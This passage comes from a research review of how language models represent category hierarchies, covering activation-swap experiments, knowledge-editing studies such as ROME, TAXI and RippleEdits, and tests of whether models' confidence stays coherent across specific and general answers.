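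A model that used only similarity would rank spears above hoses, and one that used only taxonomy would treat spears the same as ham. Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and the probability of "yes" was 0.59 to 0.68 for the measure based on human choices and 0.26 to 0.42 for the other measure. These correlations overstate the effect of similarity, because members of a category tend to be more similar to it than non-members. But the average probability of "yes" was also higher for similar pairs when members and non-members were considered separately.

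The team then used DAS to look for a part of the hidden state that represents whether B is a kind of A. For example, the base prompt might ask whether orchids inherit a property from birds, and the source prompt might ask the same about robins. Replacing that part of the base prompt's hidden state with the one from the source prompt should change the answer from "no" to "yes". The swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. As a control, the team trained DAS to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". This always worked less well, so DAS was not just memorising a link between inputs and outputs.

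Next they tested the swaps on hard pairs, where taxonomy and similarity point in opposite directions, as they do for hoses and spears. The results with the similarity measure based on human choices were:

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Swap success, mixed pairs | Swap success, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
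| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models. With the word-sense measure, however, success fell by only 0.03 to 0.05, so the degree of entanglement depends heavily on how similarity is measured. The swaps also succeed about as often as the model answers correctly, so they may be copying the model's answer, right or wrong, from one prompt to the other. If so, a purely taxonomic signal could exist earlier in the computation, before similarity affects the answer.

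The property in the question always matched the one in the premise, so it is hard to tell whether the signal represents "B is a kind of A" or just the answer "yes". A stricter test would swap the signal into a prompt that says birds are daxable and asks whether robins have feps. The answer should stay "no" if the signal represents taxonomy, but change to "yes" if it represents only the answer.

Swapping the nouns is a partial test, and it also bears on whether models represent which category is broader. If robins are daxable, it does not follow that birds are. Yet when the team swapped the category and its member, the models changed from "yes" to "no" only 24 to 49% of the time. This isn't necessarily an error, since people also generalise from robins to birds, but that inference is induction rather than inheritance.

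In the two models with the clearest results, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, the swaps at the second noun rarely worked in the reversed direction. They produced a "yes" in 6 to 16% of cases, even though the team had selected pairs for which they always worked in the normal direction. Gemma 2 9B still answered "yes" to about half of the reversed questions, so the directions at the noun seem to represent something more specific than the yes-or-no answer. They may represent which of the two categories is broader, or DAS may have learned from prompts that end with a specific noun, such as "robins", and not generalised to prompts that end with "birds". In Gemma 2 2B, the same swaps worked 71 to 77% of the time in the reversed direction, though its answers to reversed questions changed a lot with the wording of the prompt.

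### An invented taxonomy

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented both the entities and their properties, because nobody can be sure which facts about real animals a model has already read. They mixed sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely" into the continued training of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The eight entities formed a tree with three levels of two-way splits, and entities on the same branch shared more properties. These sentences contained no names for the categories and no statements that one thing was a kind of another.

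The team also taught the models a new property for one entity, then measured the property's probability for that entity's closest relative, which had never appeared with the property. This probability rose more than the probability of properties taught for entities in other categories. When the team removed the shared properties from training, the difference disappeared. In one model with a billion parameters, clustering the hidden states recovered the entire tree after training but not before.

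Shared properties can therefore produce category structure that affects what a model infers. However, the experiment can't separate taxonomy from similarity, because the entities were grouped only by their shared properties. The effect was also weaker in larger models trained on the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that grouping the entities is less necessary in larger models because they memorise each fact quickly, and they found that larger Pythia models memorised faster.

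### Hypernyms for images

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, tested whether a model can apply categories it learned from text to pictures. They connected language models to an image encoder that had never been trained on text, and trained only the projector, a small network that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process like words. The training questions were about specific categories, such as "Is there a parrot in this image?" In the strictest version, training included none of the 53 hypernyms (words for broader categories, such as "bird"), and the test used them in questions about new pictures.

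The language models still recognised the hypernyms well above chance, while versions with random weights scored close to chance. The link from parrots to birds must have come from the language models' earlier training on text. This fits the conclusion of Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*.

If the model applies a rule that crows are birds, it should not matter what the pictures labelled "crow" look like. To test this, the team shuffled the labels in two ways. Within categories, "crow" might go with pictures of penguins and "cardinal" with eagles. Across categories, "crow" might go with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus. The scores for Qwen3 8B, on a measure that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases, were:

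| Labels in training | Score for unseen hypernyms |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within categories | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 50.0 |
| Always giving the commoner answer | 39.2 |

A score of 50 is about chance. The average similarity between pictures in the same category was 0.27 with the correct labels and 0.12 after shuffling across categories. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't apply the rule to arbitrary inputs, and that the members of a category have to look somewhat alike. Hypernyms with more similar pictures also got higher scores, but how well the language model knew the hypernym in text made no detectable difference.

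However, the failure may lie in the projector. When it has to treat kayaks as crows, it may learn vectors that produce the right answers to questions about crows but don't resemble the language model's usual representation of a crow. The language model could then have a general rule but fail to apply it to those vectors. Comparing the projector's vectors with those for the word "crow" would help settle this.

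The models also did worse on the broadest categories. A kitchen tool is a tool, and a tool is hardware, so a model that applied both steps correctly would be right about hardware whenever it was right about kitchen tools. But only three of the 53 hypernyms were at the top level, and the team warns against drawing conclusions about multi-step reasoning. The training data may have fewer sentences describing a whisk as hardware than as a kitchen tool.

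## Editing what a model knows about categories

The interventions described so far last for a single run of a model. Knowledge editing permanently changes a fact the model has stored, so researchers can test what else depends on that fact. Suppose a model has learned that pitbulls are dogs and that pitbulls bark. If it infers the barking from the category, then after an edit that reclassifies pitbulls as cats, it should predict that they meow. If it stores the barking as a separate fact about pitbulls, it should still predict that they bark.

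### How an edit works

Many experiments use ROME (rank-one model editing), a 2022 method that changes one layer of the model. Each layer contains a small network whose last step multiplies a vector k, called the key, by a matrix W to produce a vector v, called the value. ROME and its successors are based on the assumption that the key identifies the entity and the value holds what the model retrieves about it (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025, *SUIT*).

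ROME takes the key at the last token of "pitbull", averaged over several contexts. It searches for a new value v* that makes the model complete "A pitbull is a type of" with "cat", then adds a matrix Δ to W so that

(W + Δ)k = v*

The simplest such matrix is

Δ = (v* − v)kᵀ / (k · k)

This matrix also affects other entities whose keys overlap with k. If the key is (1, 0) for pitbull and (0.8, 0.6) for Labrador, Labrador's value moves 0.8 times as far as pitbull's. ROME's full formula uses statistics about other keys to limit this spillover.

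The edit applies at the word "pitbull", and because the model processes text from left to right, the words that follow cannot influence the edit. The edited layer therefore changes in the same way for "A pitbull is a type of" and "A pitbull makes a sound called". Later layers have to turn that change into "cat" for the first prompt and "meow" for the second.

MEMIT, an extension of ROME, spreads the weight change over several layers and, according to *K-Edit* (2025), can make thousands of edits at once. Fine-tuning trains the model, or part of it, on the new fact. In-context editing doesn't change the weights and instead puts the new fact in the prompt, as in "Imagine that a pitbull was a kind of cat".

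### Turning a pitbull into a cat

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) seems to be the first direct test of whether changing something's category in a model also changes the properties the model gives it. The hand-written dataset has 41 categories, each with two to ten properties and four members. Two members are common (such as Labrador and Chihuahua) and two are rare (such as Pekingese and Bichon Frise). Each of the 976 edits moves a member to another category in the same broad group (animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles or instruments), so a pitbull can become a cat but not a trumpet.

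The editors received only the new category, never its properties. The model then answered multiple-choice questions. After an edit that made the Siamese a dog, for example, it had to choose whether a Siamese barks, chirps, meows or moos. Powell and colleagues used three main measures:

- Edit success is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new category to the alternatives.
- Invariance is accuracy on properties that the old and new categories share, such as having fur.
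- Consistency is accuracy on properties that only the new category has, such as meowing.

The results for Llama 2 7B were:

| | Edit success | Invariance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| ROME | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| In-context editing | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| People | – | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Random guessing would give a consistency score of about 0.25. Fine-tuning taught the model to repeat that a pitbull is a cat, but the fine-tuned model's consistency was no better than guessing. ROME tripled the unedited model's consistency, so it changed properties that the edit never mentioned. An editor that changes nothing would keep the unedited model's invariance score of 0.78, so invariance is not evidence that an edit has propagated.

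The comparison with people probably exaggerates the failure. The 19 participants read instructions explaining that an item inherits the properties of its new category, so a parrot that becomes a fish has scales. The model got no such explanation. It also missed 22% of the shared properties before any edit, and 22% of ROME's edits failed. If the successful edits had reached an accuracy of 0.78 and the failed ones had stayed at 0.14, the consistency would have been 0.78 × 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.14, or about 0.64. ROME's actual consistency of 0.43 is well below 0.64, but this gap is half as large as the gap to human performance.

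Powell and colleagues also reversed the questions, as in "One type of cow is a". ROME's edit success was then only 0.10, which makes sense because its edit takes effect at the subject's name, and here the name comes last. In-context editing scored a perfect 1.00, but they suspect that the model was just copying the name from the prompt.

TAXI provides little evidence about levels above the edited category. A pitbull that becomes a cat is still a mammal and an animal. Some edits should also change a broader category, as when a cobra becomes a dog and therefore a mammal, but the results do not separate these changes from changes to ordinary properties such as sounds and body parts.

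### Changing the definition of a category

An edit can also change the category instead of the member. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, took 452 categories from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and replaced each category's definition with that of another. For example, they redefined "military person" as someone who rides horses in races. They then checked whether the model still placed known members, such as the American general Earle Wheeler, in the category.

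The table shows results for definitions borrowed from the same broad class. The definition score is the share of the new definition's tokens that the model predicted correctly. The member score is the net share of members that the model stopped placing in the category.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: definition | Llama 2 7B: members | Mistral 7B: definition | Mistral 7B: members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 0% |
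| ROME | 92% | 33% | 96% | 11% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 31% | 95% | 17% |
| Definition in the prompt | 89% | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |

Definitions taken from a different class gave similar results, of at most 36%. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) also found that ROME changed definitions in Llama 2 but left most of the members unchanged.

However, it isn't clear that redefining a category should change what the model says about its members. If someone says that "military person" now means a jockey, they have changed how a phrase is used, not Earle Wheeler's career. The test question also followed two worked examples that used categories in the ordinary way, one of which correctly called a real publishing house a publisher. When Wang and colleagues put the new definition in the prompt, they placed it before these examples, and the examples may have led the model back to the ordinary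 meaning. That could explain why prompting did so badly here but was the best method in TAXI.

The changes that did occur are also ambiguous. A "no" answer may mean that the model applied the new definition, or that the edit damaged the model's knowledge of the category. Asking whether a jockey now counts as a military person would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Family, places and other links

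Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a much wider range of consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, changes facts about people, places and organisations. Some questions test whether related facts change as they should. For instance, if Prince gains a new sibling, that person should also have Prince as a sibling. Other questions test whether unrelated facts, such as the name of Prince's mother, stay the same. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model could answer before the edit.

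Weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the six kinds of test, and putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best overall results. Logical generalisation is the test most relevant to levels of generality, because it includes the rule that a place inside a region is also inside anything that contains the region. On this test, with edits to well-known subjects, ROME scored 22.0% on Llama 7B and prompting scored 57.2%. But the test mixes places with family relations, and Cohen and colleagues do not give separate scores. A model might reliably update the continent of a relocated city and still do badly on siblings, or the reverse.

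Many of the successes may also be repetitions of the edit. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, found that the answer to 31.9% of the questions in their RippleEdits test set about consequences or unchanged facts appears word for word in the new fact. They therefore scored these questions separately. The table gives the accuracy of a Llama model with a billion parameters on facts that should follow from the edit:

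| Method | Answer stated in the new fact | Answer not stated |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Further training on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT, better version | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Further training made the model much better at repeating the new fact but slightly worse at drawing conclusions from it. PropMEND, Liu and colleagues' own editor, did as well as the prompt when the answer was not stated. It uses a second network to adjust the weight changes that training on the fact would make. Liu and colleagues trained this network on examples of edits and their consequences, so that the edited model would answer questions about those consequences correctly.

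The scores are low partly because the model lacks some of the facts it needs for the chain of reasoning, such as who a person's siblings are. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second dataset with facts that the model mostly knew. One edit introduces Adam Jacobson, a fictional man born in the United States, and one question asks for the currency of his country of birth. When the test used kinds of relations and entities from its training, PropMEND scored 64.0%, about the same as the 63.1% from putting the fact in the prompt. When both were new, PropMEND scored 17.7%, compared with 51.9% from putting the fact in the prompt.

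A larger version of the second network, trained on more than seven times as many examples, reached 98.5% on familiar relations and entities but only 17.8% when both were new. The editor apparently learned to insert the consequences of certain kinds of fact but did not learn a general way to connect a new fact to what the model already knows.

*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly adds the consequences of an edited fact. It looks for rules in Wikidata, such as that people often have the nationality of the country they were born in, and prompts the language model to identify which rules hold generally. It then uses them to derive related facts and edits these together with the original. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%. The method is useful for keeping a model's facts consistent, but it doesn't show that the model links them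 itself, because the editor inserts the conclusions.

### Changes that spread too little and too far

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the wanted and unwanted effects of the same edits, using five editors on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each edit from RippleEdits, they assembled one set of facts that should change and another that should not. On average, 62.5% of the first set changed correctly. But 64.7% of the second set went from right to wrong.

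ROME alone reached 60.5% in this study. On the same model, Cohen and colleagues measured its logical generalisation at 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Because the editor and the model are the same, the difference must come largely from which related facts each team chose and how it scored them. The 62.5% therefore does not mean that editing has improved since RippleEdits appeared.

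The damage to other facts also makes the successes harder to interpret. An edit that pushes many answers about a subject towards the new object will get some consequences right by accident. For example, if a footballer moves to a club in Miami, a model that outputs "Miami" for most questions about him will give the right city for his work but may also give Miami as his birthplace.

Huang, Liu and colleagues found that facts that should have stayed the same were more likely to change when their keys were close to the edited fact's key. Wanted changes were more common when the two facts had similar gradients, meaning that training on either would alter the weights in similar ways. These are correlations, but they suggest that edits spread to facts that are close to the edited fact in the model's weights, whether or not they follow from it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects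 in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes the side effects mainly to correlations inside the model, which need not match the relations people expect.

### Separate facts or a misplaced edit

After an edit changes the category a model assigns to pitbulls, the model may still output that pitbulls bark. This could be because it stores barking separately from the category, or because the edit changed a part of the model that isn't used to infer barking from the category.

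The results for common and rare subjects weakly suggest separate storage. People often write about Labradors barking, so a model can learn that fact directly, but it may have to infer the same fact for a Bichon Frise. In TAXI, ROME's consistency was 0.45 for rare members and 0.40 for common ones. The activation swaps in RAVEL provide stronger support, though only for places, because they could change a city's country in Llama 2 without changing its continent.

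The best evidence that failed edits are misplaced is that the results depend heavily on the editing method. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of PropMEND to make the model answer paraphrases of the new fact, the model got only 10.6% of the consequences right. When they trained it on the consequences instead, the same model got 56.7% right. A failed ROME edit therefore can't show that the model lacks a link between a fact and its consequences. Editing only the uppermost layers also reduced the score to 41.2%.

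Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores saved hidden states after disrupting the prompt, to find which parts of the model matter for its answer. When the prompt named both a member and its category, attention in the early layers had a large effect. ROME and MEMIT do not change attention weights, so they may miss part of the link between members and categories. However, the main analysis covers only one category, publisher, and the parts of a model that matter for an answer aren't necessarily the best ones to edit.

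The mistakes models make after an edit also provide some evidence. If the related facts were separate and untouched, the model should keep giving its old answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on Llama and found the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% the model gave a reply such as "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. So edits often disturb related facts without updating them correctly. The 20.5% probably understates how often facts are untouched, though, because the sample was drawn from all the tests, including those where the old answer was still right and so couldn't count as a failure.

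A model's knowledge of a category may also depend on far more than one sentence saying what belongs to it. Sobotka and colleagues taught models an invented taxonomy purely through shared properties. When they continued training with the same names in different groups, the old grouping gradually faded, but the models learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one. If models learn real categories in a similar way, training on the sentence "a pitbull is a cat" has to counteract all the text about pitbulls in their earlier training data.

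Models also struggle when they have no old facts about a category, so old facts can't be the only obstacle. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, built a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names. A model might be given the facts that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, then tested on whether gruds are rony. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did better at such inferences with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. But when the only fact about a category was its parent, the model did poorly with either method. That case is very close to a TAXI edit, except that there is no previous category to overwrite.

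The results fit a partial link between categories and properties better than complete separation or a strict taxonomy. ROME's success at changing some properties counts against complete separation, but the changes could also come from word association. ROME searches for a value that makes the model produce "cat", and that value might also make "meow" more likely because the two words occur together. One control would be to edit in a fact that connects pitbulls with cats without making them cats, such as that pitbulls live with cats. If the model then produces "meow" for pitbulls as often as it does after the category edit, the category isn't causing the change.

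### What success in the prompt shows

In-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt, usually propagates to related facts better than changing the weights does. This shows that the model has stored at least some of the necessary facts. If a prompt states that a pitbull is a cat and the model answers that it meows, the model must already connect cats with meowing. This doesn't show that its stored knowledge of pitbulls is organised by category, because the prompt supplies the link between pitbulls and cats. Word association might also explain the answer.

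Sobotka and colleagues found a clearer sign that models can use category structure from the prompt. When facts in the prompt implied a different grouping from the one learned in training, the models used the prompt's grouping to infer which items shared a new property. A model's behaviour with a new fact in the prompt is therefore poor evidence of how it stores the facts it learned in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also used this ability to improve fine-tuning. They had a model draw inferences from the data in its prompt, then added those inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data improved generalisation, and in many cases worked better than giving the model the original data in its prompt. As with ChainEdit, the gain comes from stating consequences that the model did not derive from training on the original facts.

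### Knowledge without confidence

All of these experiments replace one definite fact with another. The edit raises the probability of "cat" above that of "dog", and the tests usually record only whether the right answer ranks first. If an edit moves Cairo to Peru and the model then places Cairo in South America, the result shows that the model's answer about the continent depends on its answer about the country. It doesn't show how confident the model is in either answer, or whether it could be uncertain about the country but still confident about the continent.

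The "unknown" replies that Cohen and colleagues recorded may not be a sign of doubt, because counting them doesn't measure probability and a strange premise could have caused them. They were even more common with the new fact in the prompt, where they made up 71% of Llama's failures. To test confidence, researchers would have to make an edit that splits the model's probability between Egypt and Libya, then measure the probability it gives to Africa. None of these studies makes such an edit.

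## Whether doubt about a specific fact extends to general ones

To test how far a model's doubt spreads, researchers need questions the model is unsure about and a measure of its confidence at more than one level of generality. They also need a standard for how those confidences should relate, which probability theory provides.

### What the rules of probability require

Suppose a model is unsure where someone was born. Nobody is born in two places, so the probability of a country is the sum of the probabilities of the places in it:

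P(Germany) = Σ P(place in Germany)

Take one of those places, the city of Ulm. Whatever probability the model does not give to Ulm goes to rival answers, which are either in Germany or elsewhere:

1 − P(Ulm) = P(rivals in Germany) + P(rivals elsewhere)

Doubt about a city extends to the country only when some of the candidate cities are in other countries. For example, a model that splits its probability between Ulm and Munich can still assign all of it to Germany, but not if the second candidate is Vienna.

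Entailment monotonicity, the rule that a claim can't be more probable than a claim it entails, follows from the sum rule. Ulm is one of the terms in the sum and no term is negative, so P(Germany) is at least P(Ulm). The sum rule is stricter, though. A model that gives Ulm 0.40, Munich 0.30 and Germany 0.45 satisfies monotonicity but breaks the sum rule, because the two cities alone add up to 0.70.

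The sum rule also applies only when categories don't overlap. Someone can be both a painter and a sculptor, so the probabilities for kinds of artist may add up to more than the probability for artist. Monotonicity still holds then, so it is the safer test for taxonomies of people or objects.

### Twenty sampled birthplaces

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Suppose 20 samples for a physicist's place of birth come out like this:

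| Answer | Samples | Share | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulm | 8 | 0.40 | Germany |
| Munich | 6 | 0.30 | Germany |
| Stuttgart | 3 | 0.15 | Germany |
| Vienna | 3 | 0.15 | Austria |

Confidence in Ulm, the leading city, is 0.40. Confidence in the state of Baden-Württemberg, which includes both Ulm and Stuttgart, is 0.55. Confidence in Germany is 0.85, since 17 of the 20 answers are there. Of the 0.60 not assigned to Ulm, 0.45 is on other answers in Germany, so only 0.15 is doubt about the country.

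Entropy expresses the same split in bits. The entropy of a set of shares is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 if all the answers agree and 2 bits if four answers are equally common. For the four cities it is 1.87 bits, which divides exactly into two parts:

H(city) = H(country) + Σ P(country) × H(city within that country)

Germany has a share of 0.85 and Austria 0.15, so the entropy between countries is 0.61 bits. Within Germany, the cities have shares of 8/17, 6/17 and 3/17, which gives 1.48 bits, or 1.26 bits when weighted by Germany's share. Austria adds nothing because Vienna is the only Austrian answer. Roughly two thirds of the uncertainty is therefore about the city within a country.

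If Vienna, Zurich and Prague replace Munich, Stuttgart and Vienna, and the counts stay the same, confidence in Ulm is still 0.40 and the entropy is still 1.87 bits. But confidence in Germany also drops to 0.40, and all of the entropy is between countries, because each city is in a different one. No measure of uncertainty about the city alone can distinguish this case from the first.

*Abstraction Alignment* (2024) applies this idea to a model's outputs in general. The method maps the possible answers onto a human taxonomy and measures how well the taxonomy accounts for the model's confusions. A model that has learned human categories should confuse apples with other fruits more often than with motorcycles.

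### Merging samples into a coarser answer

Tests of factual knowledge usually accept only the most specific answer. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with answers at several levels of detail, to measure how much knowledge such tests miss. The researchers started from an existing set of questions and had Google's PaLM 2-L write the coarser answers, using short descriptions from Wikidata. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the accepted answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

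The levels do not always follow a taxonomy. For example, the answers to a question about who August von Hayek's child is are "Friedrich Hayek" and "an economist". The team checked a sample of 124 questions by hand and found that every answer was true. However, 6% of the questions had an answer too trivial to count, such as "a music label" for a question about a singer's label, and another 9% had an answer that was no coarser than the one before it.

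When PaLM 2-L answered in the usual way, it gave a correct answer at the most specific level for 49.5% of the questions and a correct but coarser one for another 5.6%. The second figure is small mainly because the model nearly always answered at the most specific level. The scoring compares words, so if the accepted answers were Ulm, Baden-Württemberg and Germany, "Munich" would get no credit even though Munich is in Germany. We therefore can't infer much from the 5.6% about how often the model could have named the right country.

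Yona and colleagues then introduced DRAG (decoding with response aggregation), which works in two steps:

1. The model answers the question several times with random sampling.
2. A language model reads the answers and states what they have in common, or replies that it doesn't know if they share nothing meaningful.

ChatGPT gave several birth dates for Mark Bils, a professor, including 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three are wrong, but merging them gives the correct year, 1958. With DRAG, which merges answers in this way, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points when coarser answers could count as correct. For the smaller PaLM 2-M, the share of questions with a correct but coarser answer rose from about 5% to 20%, and wrong answers fell from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Methods that let the model say "I don't know" reduced errors by a similar amount, but the model then declined as many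 as 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under DRAG.

So a model's conflicting answers often fall under one correct general answer, as in the first birthplace example. This was especially clear for obscure subjects. Accuracy on the most specific answers dropped steeply for subjects with fewer Wikipedia page views, but accuracy on coarser answers levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know about rare entities, but in less detail.

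Guessing could explain part of this. As the team points out, a model that has never read about someone with a Russian-sounding name can still guess Russia, but is unlikely to guess the city. One control would be to ask about invented people with similar names and count how often the samples agree on a country. If they agree nearly as often as for real people, the agreement comes from the name.

DRAG also doesn't calculate a probability for each level. Its answer should be consistent with all the samples, so the three Vienna samples would change the answer from "Germany" to something like "Central Europe". *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) uses the most specific answer that at least 16 of 20 samples support, which allows for a few outliers and would give "Germany" here.

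### Adding up answers and asking separately

If researchers estimate a model's confidence in a city and in its country from the same set of samples, the estimates can't violate monotonicity. Every sample that names Ulm also counts towards Germany, so Germany's share is at least as large as Ulm's, even if a program picked the cities at random. Researchers can test monotonicity only by asking about the city and the country in separate conversations.

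Suppose the model from the first example has to name the country directly. Its confidence in Germany could come out in several ways:

- **About 0.85.** The model's answers about the country match its answers about the city, and its doubt extends only as far as it should.
- **About 0.45.** Doubt about the city has spread to the country, as it would if the model relied on a single signal for how familiar the physicist is.
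- **About 0.98.** The model knows the country better than its guesses at the city suggest, perhaps because it has read that the physicist was German.

All three results are above 0.40, so none violates monotonicity. Violations show that a model's confidence is inconsistent across levels, but a model could have no violations even though its doubt spreads much too far. Detecting that requires comparing the direct answer with the sum.

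### Three measures and a 31% violation rate

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested monotonicity with three measures of confidence:

- **Stated confidence.** The model answers, then gives a probability that its answer is correct.
- **True-or-false confidence.** The model reads a question with a proposed answer and judges whether it is correct. Its confidence is P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)), taken from the token probabilities.
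- **Agreement among samples.** The model answers 16 times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Confidence in an answer is its group's share of the total, leaving out refusals and unfinished answers.

Matta and colleagues use questions that take two steps to answer. One such question might be "What is the currency of the country where this singer was born?" The comparison question supplies the correct result of the first step, as in "What is the currency of Laos?" They argue that a model should be at least as confident in its answer to the comparison question, because it leaves less to work out.

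In the main experiment, on a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family, agreement among samples violated this rule for 31.0% of the questions. The reported rate for scores close to certainty was 4.9%.

The lower figure is misleading because the rule allows ties. A model passes if it reports a confidence of 1.0 for both questions, so a model that reported 1.0 for everything would always pass. The stated and true-or-false scores were nearly all at the extremes, so there were few opportunities for violations.

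The confidences for all the different answers to a question should add up to 1, but the totals were off by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for true-or-false confidence. In the birthplace example, a model might say it is 95% sure each time it names one of the four cities. The four confidences then add up to 3.8, and the three German cities alone give Germany a probability of 2.85.

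Near-certain scores were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, agreement among samples would rank the right one higher about 83% of the time, compared with 56% for stated confidence, 60% for true-or-false confidence and 50% for guessing.

### How much of the 31% is incoherent belief

Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation can come from the model's beliefs or from the way researchers measure them. They argue that in either case the scores can't be treated as probabilities, for instance to decide when a model should abstain. That is reasonable for practical purposes, but the 31% is probably too high as a measure of inconsistency in the model's beliefs.

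One reason is that the entailment can fail when the model gets the first step wrong. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the singer having been born in Japan, so it answers "yen" with a confidence of 0.9. The comparison question then gives the country as Laos, and the model answers "kip" with a confidence of 0.7. This drop in confidence is not a contradiction, because the answers are about different countries and being right about the yen would not guarantee being right about the kip. The rule applies straightforwardly only when the model gives the same answer to both questions.

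Sixteen samples are also few enough for chance to reverse the order. If the leading answer's true share were 0.7 for both questions, the harder question would get the higher measured share in about 42% of comparisons. If the true shares were 0.7 for the harder question and 0.8 for the easier one, this would still happen about one time in five. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not responsible, because taking more samples increased the differences they saw. But that check measured how much confidence changed between paraphrases of a question, rather than monotonicity.

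Leaving out refusals can inflate measured confidence, especially on hard questions. If 14 of a model's 16 samples are "I don't know" and the other two give the same answer, its measured confidence is 1.0. Two-step questions probably cause more refusals than their easier counterparts, which would produce apparent violations.

The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, can have a similar effect. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its own probabilities. At 0.5, the setting in this experiment, sampling squares the probability of each token and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the leading answer. Imagine a model that gives 0.5 to one German city and 0.05 to each of ten Austrian towns, with each name a single token. At 0.5, the German city's share becomes

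0.25 / (0.25 + 10 × 0.0025) = 0.91

If the same model is asked to name the country, it gives Germany and Austria equal probabilities, and squaring leaves them equal. Its measured confidence therefore falls from 0.91 for the city to 0.50 for the country, although its underlying probabilities follow the rule exactly. The effect is harder to predict when a model reasons before answering, as Qwen did here, but tests of city and country should still sample at a temperature of 1 to avoid it.

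In smaller runs with other models, the violation rate ranged from 14% for Llama 3.2 3B to 40% for Llama 3 8B. Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B fell between 22% and 28%. The standard errors of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points imply that each figure comes from only about 14 to 40 questions, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

The test's main limitation is that it did not use a taxonomy. Both questions in a pair ask for the same kind of thing, such as a currency, and neither answer is more general than the other. The result is a reason to check whether a model's confidence in a city is consistent with its confidence in the country, but it does not show how often the two are inconsistent.

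### Newer tests with forecasts and supplied evidence

Few studies have asked a model separately for its confidence in a general claim and in a more specific claim about the same remembered fact. The closest recent tests use predictions or evidence given in the prompt instead of remembered facts.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used nested forecasts. If Russia controls at least 75% of Donbass on a given date, it also controls at least 70%, so the 75% claim can't be more probable than the 70% claim. Yet when they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about each in separate chats, it gave the 75% claim a probability of 0.8 and the 70% claim 0.6. It also gave a higher probability to Nvidia's share price closing below $140 at some point in 2026 than to it closing below $150.

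Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten sets of questions for each of three rules: monotonicity, agreement between differently worded versions of a question, and whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the answers to more than half of the sets broke the rule for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a set were asked in one chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of probabilities that persists between conversations.

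Both results in this comparison call for some caution. Each monotonicity set had six thresholds, or 15 pairs, and a single reversed pair counted as a violation however small the difference. Since the model gave one randomly sampled number per threshold, modest noise could produce a high failure rate. In a single chat, the thresholds came in order, so the model could pass by never giving a number higher than the one before.

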